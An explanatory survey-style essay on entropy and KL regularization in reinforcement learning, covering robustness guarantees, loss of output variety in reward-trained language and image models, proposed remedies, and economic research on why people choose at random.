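A newer theorem connects the two versions. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the adversary an explicit budget ε, building on a proof in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For a single decision, the adversary can choose any reward that satisfies

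α ln Σ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ ε,

and the policy's worst-case reward is its expected reward plus α times its entropy, minus ε. A budget of zero gives the 2019 set, with the rewards above it included, and a budget of α ln n gives the KL set with a uniform reference.

Since ε is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect which policy is best. A designer who fears large errors and one who fears small errors would choose the same mixture if they used the same α. A bigger budget only lets the adversary lower all the rewards together, and no policy can protect against that. The mixture depends on how far the errors on different actions can diverge, which α controls.

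### When the environment changes

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the argument to an adversary who alters how the world responds to actions. The theorem requires positive rewards and randomness in the environment with finite entropy. It also requires training on a different, pessimistic reward:

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(next situation | s, a),

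where T is the number of steps in a run. The logarithm penalizes very low rewards heavily, so two steps that pay 5 each score better than one that pays 1 and one that pays 9. The other part favors places where the outcome of an action is already random, which leaves an adversary less to exploit.

An agent that maximizes this pessimistic reward plus entropy also maximizes a lower bound on its worst-case performance across a set of altered environments. An adversary picks the environment from this set, and a budget limits how rare it can make transitions that were common in training. The budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the run, so more random policies have larger sets. But the policy that maximizes the lower bound may not have the best worst-case performance. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute unless the environment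 is equally random everywhere.

Their experiments compared soft actor-critic with standard reinforcement learning on simulated robots. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The standard policy always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the entropy-trained policy used many routes, some of which still worked. When the researchers instead knocked the puck sideways after 20 steps, only the policy trained with the largest α still succeeded after the bigger displacements.

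In another task, inserting a peg into a hole, the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the movement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters only the entropy-trained policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. On tasks where the masses of objects changed, entropy training with a large α performed at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

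Adding noise to a standard policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the entropy-trained agent moved precisely past them and moved more randomly later, where there was room. It often got around a new obstacle. A standard policy with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but only by straying into the penalized regions.

These results are good evidence that knowing several ways to do a task helps when one of them stops working, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The experiments seem to use the tasks' ordinary rewards, not the pessimistic version. A solid barrier also falls outside the set of changes the theorem covers, because it reduces the probability of some once-common movements to zero, and the theorem's measure of change divides each transition's old probability by its new one.

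Another test, on four standard control tasks, scored policies by the worst reward in the protected set, and only policies trained with an entropy term did well. But that worst reward is r − ln π, and its average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, so the test scored all the policies on the objective that entropy training maximizes.

Eysenbach and Levine stress that the protection appears only when α is fairly large, whereas automatic tuning usually ends with a small one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) tested a simulated one-legged hopper at eleven levels of disturbance. At the middle level, the average score was 0.31 for a policy trained with α = 0.1, 0.67 with α = 0.4 and 0.54 with α = 0.5. More entropy generally helped, but not with every increase in α. Zhang and colleagues found that it can cause outright failure in tasks that need precise control.

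### Whether real errors look like this

The protected sets come from the algebra of entropy, not from a study of the mistakes designers make, and some ordinary mistakes fit them badly.

Suppose the office's curry rating of 8 should be 6, while the ratings of 7 for soup and 5 for salad are correct. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, the softmax policy's guarantee is 7.25, but its actual average is 6.2. The guarantee fails because this error lies outside the set of changes it covers. The condition on the adversary implies that the average reward across the dishes can never fall, so the adversary cannot lower curry's reward without raising another dish's. A budget of 2.24 would be enough to include this error, but the guarantee would then fall to 6.11. The policy does meet that guarantee, but this is not very reassuring, since always ordering soup would earn 7.

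The worst case can also be a mistake that a designer is unlikely to make. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A designer might well overrate the pill, but is unlikely to set the reward for moving toward the water too low.

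The set also doesn't reflect which errors are likely to occur together. Mixing protects only against errors that can affect one action without affecting another. If the menu lists the same tomato soup under two names, the adversary can lower the reward of one listing and raise that of the other, so the agent appears to gain protection by splitting its orders between them. But a bad batch of soup would spoil both, and splitting the orders wouldn't help.

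A KL penalty with a well-chosen reference policy is a better fit for at least one real problem, which is that reward models are least reliable on texts the original model would rarely write. Under the penalty's condition, the adversary can lower the reward for any single action a by at most α ln(1/π_ref(a)). This limit is 0.69α for a text with a probability of one half under the reference policy, and 13.8α for a text with a probability of one in a million. For the rarer text, the adversary barely has to raise other rewards to make a large cut. The penalty therefore guards most strongly against overrated texts that the original model would rarely write.

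In theory, a designer could start from a list of plausible rewards and work back to an entropy problem. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any such list, some reward makes the entropy-maximizing policy the one with the best worst-case result. Their proof uses the logarithm of the best policy as the reward, so the designer must already know that policy. They also tested an approximate method that doesn't require knowing it. On ten problems with five actions and five candidate rewards, this method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random. Ordinary entropy training instead starts with the reward the agent trains on, which then determines the reward errors the policy is protected against.

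The 2026 paper points out that the sets are also misleading because many of the rewards in them differ but rank policies the same way. For example, if two actions lead to the same place, raising both rewards equally changes no decision. Over longer runs, a designer can add a bonus for moving to a "better" situation and subtract the same amount for leaving it without changing the ranking, a technique called potential-based reward shaping. Liu and colleagues prove that removing such duplicates from the set leaves the worst-case value unchanged. Their method for doing so raised returns by 9% to 38% on eight tasks with an entropy term, apparently by making the problem easier to learn.

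They also tested training with incorrect rewards. For simulated robots that should run forward, they shifted the reward at random during training so that moving backward could also be rewarded, then scored the robots on the original reward. With an ordinary entropy term, a two-legged walker averaged 2,862 points after training on the correct reward but −260 after training with a shift of size 3. With the new method, it averaged 3,386 and −188. We cannot tell from this comparison how much the entropy term helped, because it includes no robot trained without entropy or KL regularization. The researchers constructed these errors themselves, but even an error as simple as rewarding the wrong direction overwhelmed whatever protection the term gave.

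### Insurance and taste

Both of the 2019 theorems justify a random policy for an agent that does not care about variety. The searcher wants one cookie as soon as possible, and the player facing the adversary wants reward. Economists describe a similar caution in people called ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that also need not involve enjoying randomness. But the theorems justify a random policy only for a forgetful search for a fixed goal, or for a worst case drawn from a set with a particular shape.

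The equivalence with an adversary holds for every policy, not only the best one. An agent that likes entropy and an agent that fears this particular adversary therefore rank all policies in the same order, and no record of their choices at a fixed α could tell them apart. But they should respond differently to proof that the reward was right. An agent that wanted only protection would no longer have a reason to randomize, while one that liked unpredictability still would.

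## What variety survives when language models are trained with reward

Someone who asks a chatbot for ten café names wants ten different names, and a chemist who uses a language model to propose molecules wants many candidates. Developers often train such models with a KL term, so the variety that remains after training depends partly on which distribution that term favors.

### What the KL term preserves

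The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with an extra reward for answers that the reference policy already favors. If y is a whole answer, the extra reward is α ln π_ref(y), and adding it to r(y) in the softmax formula gives the best policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

*RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/α) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. On this reading, training moves the model toward a particular distribution over answers, which may or may not be varied.

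Suppose a math problem has two valid proofs. Before reward training, the model writes the common proof 30% of the time, the rare proof 2% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Either proof earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

| Policy | Common proof | Rare proof | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Best policy at α = 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% |
| Best policy at α = 0.1 | 93.74% | 6.25% | 0.01% |
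| Best policy at α = 0.001 | 93.75% | 6.25% | almost 0 |

The common proof is 15 times as likely as the rare one in every row, because both have the same reward and the exponentials cancel. Similarly, a Bayesian who learned only that an answer was correct would not revise the odds between two correct answers. The KL term preserves the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded answers, whatever the value of α. An extra entropy bonus as strong as the KL term would reduce the odds to 3.9 to 1, but it would also flatten the distribution over wrong answers.

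### When rewards differ slightly

In mode collapse, a model settles on one or a few kinds of output when many would do. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, a collapsed policy is the correct solution to the training problem, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimization would not prevent collapse.

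Their main example uses α = 0.001, a common strength in language-model training. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the best policy makes the higher-reward answer more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same strength, without a KL term, gives the same odds. If a reward model scores one poem 1.0 and another 0.9, it probably cannot distinguish their quality that precisely, but the best policy would almost never write the second poem.

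When the better answer is also the rarer one, α determines which of the two ends up more likely. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two good answers rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and made the lower-reward answer 6.7 times as likely as the other under the reference policy. The formula makes the two equally likely at α = 0.132. Between α = 0.083 and α = 0.31, neither is more than three times as likely as the other. At α = 0.001, the better answer is more than 10^107 times as likely. An α that balances one pair of answers would therefore need to change for a pair with a different reward gap.

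Some researchers have tried to keep more variety by reversing the KL penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can match both peaks of a two-peaked distribution with either direction. The common description, that the usual direction fits one peak and the reversed direction covers all of them, applies when the model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two peaks.

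The reversed penalty still leads to a different best policy, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. If the two poems were the only options, the better one would be 200 times as likely as the other at α = 0.001. This ratio is far smaller than 10^43, but a user would still rarely see the second poem. Equally good answers again keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under the reference model.

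### Rewarding good answers for being rare

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes only the rewards. In each batch, it finds the answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold and takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + α [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

The rarer a good answer is under the reference policy, the more extra reward it gets. Among good answers, this adjustment cancels the part of the KL penalty that favors familiar ones. The way the policy divides probability among them then affects only the entropy part, which is highest when they are equally likely. In the proof example with α = 0.1, the rare proof's reward rises from 1 to 1.27, and the best policy writes each proof half the time.

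To test this, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL term, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often while still learning the required format.

The formula for the best policy cannot fully explain the ordinary runs. That policy keeps the original odds, which make 1 more likely than 2, so a run that ended with only 2s was not at the optimum. Something in the learning process must also have removed variety.

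A harder test used creative requests to chatbots. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one reward model and used a different reward model to score its responses to new prompts.

| Model | Reward on new prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
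| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA with the reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reward training made wording more varied but meaning less varied, so a researcher who counted only word sequences would have missed the decline. MARA earned the highest rewards on new prompts but did not restore variety of meaning. Its lead in distinct kinds of answer is also uncertain, since the standard errors are about 0.25.

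One likely reason is that MARA treats every string as a separate answer. If a model can phrase one idea in a hundred acceptable ways and another in only two, an even split over strings gives the first idea 98% of the probability. In drug discovery tests, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, but they did not span a wider range of structures.

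### Whether expected reward is to blame

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on expected reward itself. They study a policy-gradient learner that uses exact averages. The log odds between answers i and j change at the rate

p(i)A(i) − p(j)A(j),

where A is an answer's reward minus the current average. This is the same feedback that led the lunch program to favor soup. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the odds grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration method, entropy term or learning algorithm.

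The equation is correct but does not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose two answers are right and earn 1, while wrong answers earn 0. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, the average reward is 1 − w, so each right answer earns w more than average. The log odds between the right answers therefore change at a rate of w times the difference in their probabilities, and this drift fades as the model stops making mistakes.

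The table shows the solutions to the equations for a model that initially gives probabilities of 30% and 20% to the two right answers and 50% to the single wrong one.

| Odds between the right answers | Training time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 5.6 | 16% |
| 10 to 1 | 335 | 0.17% |
| 100 to 1 | 36,000 | 0.001% |

Raising the odds from 10:1 to 100:1 takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 10:1, so the odds grow roughly with the square root of time. They grow faster when there are many wrong answers, or when the algorithm rescales rewards as GRPO does, but still as a power of time. Unequal rewards do not make the growth exponential either. If the probability of every worse answer shrank exponentially, the lost reward would too, but Mei and colleagues proved that it cannot shrink faster than 1/t for this type of learner.

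How much variety survives also depends on the training algorithm. The idealized natural policy gradient that Müller and Cayci study changes each answer's log probability at a rate equal to its advantage, so two equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other. A model can maximize expected reward whether or not it drops one of two equally good answers.

Real training also involves sampling noise. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, simulated a model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Even when those three started out equally likely, GRPO came to favor one of them in every run, the first in three runs and each of the others in one. Chance put one answer slightly ahead, and the updates widened its lead.

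Noise can reduce variety even when the reward favors no answer over another. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyze a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with the same reward. The average update is zero, but if entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each update, random steps lower it more than they raise it on average. The same argument applies when every sample gets a penalty, though discouraging common answers might seem likely to increase variety. In an experiment with this penalty, entropy had rare but pronounced drops, as the theory predicts.

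### Whether an entropy term prevents the drift

Sinha and colleagues write that their equation also holds with entropy bonuses and KL terms, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding either kind of term changes the objective, and their proof does not include one.

An entropy term gives rarer answers a larger bonus, so the odds stop changing once the model reaches the softmax policy. Mei and colleagues proved that this learner converges to that policy when α is fixed, which confirms that the theorem does not apply to training with an entropy term.

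A weak entropy term may still act too late. Suppose the right answers have reached a 90/10 split between two answers. With α = 0.1, the term's pull toward an even split outweighs the drift once fewer than about 6% of answers are wrong. With α = 0.001, this happens only once fewer than about 0.05% are wrong. By then the rarer answer may have stopped appearing in the samples, so training can't reinforce it.

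### Dividing reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling as a remedy, which divides each outcome's reward by the share of samples in the current batch that reached it. If 15 of 16 samples give one right answer and the last gives a different right answer, the last sample gets 15 times as much reward as each of the others.

With exact probabilities, the learner ends up producing each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. If curry is rated 8, soup 7 and salad 5, it chooses curry 40% of the time, soup 35% and salad 25%. Multiplying every rating by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, while adding two points to each makes them more even. A softmax policy is instead unaffected by adding two points to every rating, but its probabilities change when the ratings are multiplied by ten.

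On average, the scaled updates increase Σ r(y) ln π(y). This sum falls without limit as the probability of any rewarded outcome approaches zero, however large the rewards for the others. Unlike a bonus that only supports exploration, it therefore favors covering all the rewarded outcomes even after the learner has found them.

The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers. In one type, the model proposes diagrams of cause and effect that fit some observations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a KL term and measured what share of the valid answers its samples recovered.

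| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains on a direct measure of variety, but in further tests on the cause-and-effect puzzles, recovery ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the batch size and a limit on how much the method could raise a rare answer's reward. The drug-discovery results are harder to interpret because the baseline seems to depend heavily on the settings. Inverse probability scaling found 1,580 molecules above the stricter threshold on one task, compared with 418 for REINVENT, but GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT runs found 1,614 on a task with the same name.

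Another experiment separates variety in outcomes from variety in actions. On a grid, 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 lead to another that gives the same reward. An agent that perfectly maximized reward plus entropy over the whole run would use every rewarded path equally often, and so reach the first goal 83% of the time. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy term reached it nearly 100% of the time. With inverse probability scaling, the agent reached the two goals about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each. The method could balance the goals because the researchers had specified what counted as a different outcome.

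### Variety among right answers

Lochab and colleagues start from the fact that a 0-or-1 reward does not depend on how a model divides its probability among right answers. They cite work by Wu and colleagues as further evidence that a model can stay uncertain about its next token while its solutions become less varied.

Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization, uses the objective

ln Z − α KL(u ‖ q),

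where Z is now the total probability of a right answer, q is the model's distribution among right answers, and u is an even split among them. For any positive α, the best policy gives only right answers and makes them all equally likely. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, this penalty sets up no trade-off between correctness and variety at the optimum. In practice, the method shifts credit toward rarer right answers. If a batch contains one right answer 15 times and another once, GRPO gives the rarer answer 6% of the credit for right answers. The new method gives it 15% at α = 0.2, the strength in the main experiments.

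The researchers trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Each cell shows the average percentage solved on a single attempt, followed by the percentage solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with an entropy term | Uniform-correct optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 41.6 / 75.0 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
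| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

The new method did best over 64 attempts on all three models, though the smallest model scored about two points lower on a single attempt. Lochab and colleagues also measured the fraction of equations in a correct solution that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.215 for their method, and 0.154 with an ordinary entropy term, so the bonus for randomness went with less variety among correct solutions.

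An ordinary entropy term rewards spreading probability over wrong answers as well as right ones, and in the 20-output simulation, making it stronger steadily increased the share of wrong answers. A second problem arises in GRPO, which compares the answers sampled for each question. When all of them are right, the reward signal is zero and only the entropy bonus changes the model.

Lochab and colleagues claim that a weak enough entropy term makes the best policy uniform over right answers, with no probability on wrong ones. This is slightly too strong, because the softmax formula gives each wrong answer exp(−1/α) times the probability of a right one, where α is the weight of the entropy term. That probability is tiny for one wrong answer, but it can add up across all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so an entropy term over whole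 answers would make the best policy wrong most of the time unless α were below about 0.0001.

A fall in total entropy can also be harmless. Huang and colleagues split total entropy into the uncertainty over whether an answer is right, the entropy among right answers and the entropy among wrong ones, with the last two weighted by how often each kind occurs. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as right ones. Suppose the entropy is 60 among wrong answers and 20 among right ones. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90% and those two values stay the same, total entropy falls from 48.6 to 24.3, although the right answers are as varied as before. This may partly explain why Cui and colleagues found that scores rose as entropy fell.

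Huang and colleagues therefore apply the KL penalty only to the distribution among right answers. The model can abandon wrong answers without penalty, but it is penalized for changing the reference odds between right ones. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL term that preserved right answers about equally well. But the penalty also preserves any imbalance among right answers in the reference model, so the common proof in the earlier example would stay 15 times as likely as the rare one. Uniform-correct optimization would make the two equally likely.

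### Image models that lose variety at constant entropy

In some image models, policy entropy does not change when the images become less varied. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model predicts an average next image and the procedure adds a fixed amount of noise. Training changes the average but not the amount of noise, so the entropy of each step stays constant. The images can still become more alike because the model can learn to turn different starting noise into similar pictures.

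Tan and colleagues propose perceptual entropy, which measures variation in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. Slightly resizing the eyes in a portrait barely changes these features, while a different pose or background changes them a lot. They add this measure to the reward. They tested it on the image model FLUX.dev, with 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many effectively different images each set of 100 contained.

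| Model | Score from the training reward | Score from another reward model | Effectively different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.226 | 1.089 | 5.14 |
| Reward training alone | 0.243 | 1.375 | 2.82 |
| With an ordinary entropy term | 0.240 | 1.362 | 2.74 |
| With a KL term | 0.233 | 1.289 | 3.64 |
| With perceptual entropy, α = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 4.10 |
| With perceptual entropy, α = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 6.41 |

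Reward training nearly halved the number of effectively different images, and the ordinary entropy term recovered none of the loss. At the higher strength, perceptual entropy produced more variety than the original model had, but it also removed about half the improvement in the training reward. This version used features from a different network than the one used to compute the last column, so the gain in variety is not just an artifact of training on the test measure. But the gain does depend on which differences such networks detect, and these may not be the ones people notice.

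### Variety as an end or a means

The ordinary KL term only rewards staying close to the reference policy. Uniform-correct optimization comes closer to expressing a value for variety, since its best policy stays evenly mixed over correct responses after training. But its main benchmark measures whether at least one of 64 attempts is right, so a model that solved every problem the same way each time would get a perfect score. Lochab and colleagues use variety mainly to get more problems right. Huang and colleagues have a similar aim and judge their penalty partly by how well the model does on problems harder than those it trained on.

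MARA and inverse probability scaling also keep good answers in the mixture permanently, and their designers count distinct outputs when they judge success. In drug discovery, though, variety is a means to a further goal, because having more candidates gives a chemist a better chance of finding one that works. Variety is more like an end in the HypoSpace tests, which score how many valid answers a model can produce rather than whether it finds a best one.

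Tan and colleagues use perceptual entropy to keep images varied during training, because varied images give the model more to learn from, and afterwards, because users need different faces, layouts and styles. With the perceptual entropy term at its higher strength, they also accept a lower reward in return for more variety, as someone who valued variety would. To get this variety, they had to replace the policy's entropy with a measure of how different the images look.

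## Whether people who choose at random have a taste for variety

People often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Economists call this stochastic choice, and many of them describe it with the formula behind entropy training, which adds a term for randomness to expected utility. If people whose choices fit this formula enjoyed variety, an entropy term in a machine would look more like a value. However, several explanations lead to the same formula, and most of them don't involve enjoying variety.

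### Four explanations for one formula

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who choose the probabilities p that maximize

Σ [u(z) p(z) − c(p(z))],

where u(z) is the utility of option z and c is a convex function that can reward spreading probability over several options. This is called perturbed utility. If c(p) = α p ln p, the person maximizes expected utility plus α times entropy, and the result is the softmax formula, which economists call logit.

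The most common explanation for random choice is hidden shocks to taste. A diner's liking for each dish is its usual utility u plus a shock ε that changes from day to day. The diner always orders the dish they like most that day, but the choices look random to an observer who can't see the shocks. Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x/α)).

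To see why this produces a softmax, give each dish the number T = exp(−(u + ε)/α), so that the best dish of the day has the smallest T. With Gumbel shocks, T behaves like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, at a rate of exp(u/α). When several such events race, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

p(a) = exp(u(a)/α) / Σ exp(u(b)/α).

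Another explanation for random choice is that choosing precisely takes effort. Suppose a diner's tastes never change, but a diner who makes no effort picks each of n dishes equally often, and moving away from that even split lowers the diner's reward by α per unit of KL divergence. For a given menu, this penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus, so the best policy is the same softmax.

If curry is worth 8, soup is worth 7 and α is 1, both diners order curry 73% of the time. The diner with changing tastes never makes a mistake, while the careless one would order curry every day if choosing carefully took no effort. Their choice probabilities match on every menu, so we couldn't tell them apart by how often they choose each dish.

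The exact match depends on the entropy form. Suppose instead that c(p) = p²/2 and three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.3. The person then picks the worst option 15% of the time against the best and 20% of the time against the second, but never when all three are available. Independent shocks with the same distribution can't produce this pattern, because if they sometimes lift the worst option above each of the others separately, they must sometimes lift it above both at once.

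Ambiguity aversion also leads to the entropy formula, for much the same reason that an entropy term protects a learning agent against a reward chosen by an adversary. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a person who is unsure of their own utilities and imagines an opponent who changes those utilities in the most harmful way. If the opponent incurs a penalty of α exp(−ε/α) for adding ε to an option's utility, it does best by giving the largest bonuses to the options the person rarely picks. The person therefore spreads their choices to avoid missing those bonuses.

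The last explanation is that people like mixing, and α measures how much. *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1988) showed that logit demand follows from an entropy-type utility, which can represent a single consumer who seeks variety. But that consumer may be a fictional summary of many people. If 731 office workers always eat curry and 269 always eat soup, their combined orders look like those of one person who likes some of each.

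### Why expected utility rules out wanting a coin flip

Expected utility theory assumes the independence axiom. If A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise must be at least as good as one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Both gambles have the same chance of giving C, so C should not affect which is better.

Suppose a diner likes curry and soup equally and can flip a coin, with heads for curry and tails for soup. Ordering curry is the same as getting curry on both heads and tails, so it differs from the coin flip only on tails, where the diner gets curry instead of soup. Since the diner likes the dishes equally, the axiom requires indifference between the coin flip and ordering curry. If the diner liked curry more, the coin flip would be worse than curry. The coin flip can't be strictly better than both dishes in either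 case.

An entropy term with weight α breaks the axiom, because it makes an even coin flip between two equally good dishes worth 0.69α more than either dish. People whose choices vary only because of hidden shocks to their tastes obey the axiom at each moment, so they should never pay to flip a coin. An experimenter can therefore offer a coin flip for a small fee to help distinguish the two explanations, which choice frequencies alone can't do.

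People may choose to flip a coin for reasons unrelated to variety. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people could take €7.50 for themselves, split €10 evenly with another person, or let a coin flip decide. About a third chose to randomize. When the options were money or a mug for themselves alone, only 6% did. People seem to have chosen the coin flip mainly to settle a conflict between selfishness and generosity.

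### Mixing to get a better gamble

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models people who randomize on purpose. Given a menu of gambles, such a person considers every gamble they could create by mixing the ones on offer. They have a stable ranking of the final odds over prizes, and they choose the mixture whose odds they rank highest. They gain nothing from the act of randomizing itself.

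This requires a ranking that violates independence. For example, a person might give every gamble a bold score and a cautious score, average each score over the possible prizes, and rank the gambles by the product of the two averages.

| Gamble | Bold score | Cautious score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Safe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Even mix of jackpot and safe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
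| Compromise | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.76 |

When all three gambles are available, the person chooses the jackpot half the time and the safe gamble half the time, and never the compromise. If the safe gamble is removed, the person chooses the compromise 89% of the time and the jackpot only 11% of the time, so the jackpot is attractive only in combination with the safe gamble.

Under random utility, removing an option can never make another one less likely to be chosen, a property called regularity. If the jackpot is the best of three options on a given day, it is still the best when one of the others is removed. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a continuous version of their model must violate regularity in some cases, unless the person randomizes only to break ties.

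Fudenberg and colleagues show that perturbed utility also satisfies regularity. Removing an option from a softmax, for example, raises the probabilities of all the others. The entropy formula therefore describes the wrong kind of mixing for a person who hedges, because under it options can be substitutes but not complements.

Regularity often fails in experiments, but these failures aren't always evidence for deliberate mixing. In one well-known case, people choose a product more often after a seller adds a clearly worse version of it. A model of deliberate mixing can't explain this, because a clearly worse option is never part of the best mixture.

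### Asking the same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people choose inconsistently on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of gambles, each with four equally likely payments in tokens worth five cents. In the first part, each of ten questions came up three times, separated by other questions. Later, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, after the researchers had told the students they would repeat.

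Only one round from the two parts counted for payment. A student who answered A, B and A therefore had a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B if that question was drawn. Varying the answers created a mixture of A and B, not a portfolio of bets that could offset each other.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. In the first part, each of the ten questions also appeared a fourth time, when students could pay one token to have the computer flip a coin, and 29% did so at least once. Nearly all the switching happened on "hard" questions, such as a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a gamble that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

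Smaller tests gave similar results. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students at Caltech switched between answers. Thirty-four percent of students choosing between payments at different dates also switched, as did 42% of students dividing money among themselves and two others.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students randomized on purpose. When the same hard question was asked repeatedly in a row, the median student took 7 seconds to answer the first time and 2 seconds after that, as if carrying out a plan. In a questionnaire, 79% of the students who had switched answers gave explanations that independent readers classified as deliberate. Most of these explanations mentioned hedging, diversification or the different risks of the gambles.

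One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". When only one round is paid, varying the answers can't raise the expected number of tokens above what the better gamble offers. So some deliberate mixing may come from a mistaken belief that several answers work like several investments.

The conclusion also depends on Agranov and Ortoleva's assumption that hidden shocks don't change a person's tastes while the person answers one question three times in a row. They acknowledge that their data don't rule out tastes that change with each answer.

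In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and different gambles. The students answered inconsistently in 34% of easy cases and 38% of hard ones when the repetitions were spaced apart, and in 20% and 27% when they came in a row. The paper attributes the remaining switching to attention moving between striking features, such as the chance of winning nothing. It argues that difficulty doesn't explain the switching, but its easy set includes a pair of gambles with the same expected value, so "easy" didn't always mean that one option was much better.

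### Chosen mixtures and inconsistent choices

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue that most inconsistency comes from noise in judging options of similar value. They point out that the options in the original experiment's easy questions differed in expected value by 15 to 60 tokens, while those in the hard questions differed by at most 7.25 tokens. A small error could therefore change the answer to the questions labeled "hard".

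They compared inconsistency with deliberate mixing by having 103 students in Zurich choose between 37 pairs of gambles, four times each, with other questions in between. The students then saw each pair again and could choose an exact mixture by picking an urn with zero to four balls for each gamble. Someone who wanted a 75% chance of the first gamble could have produced it earlier by choosing that gamble three times out of four.

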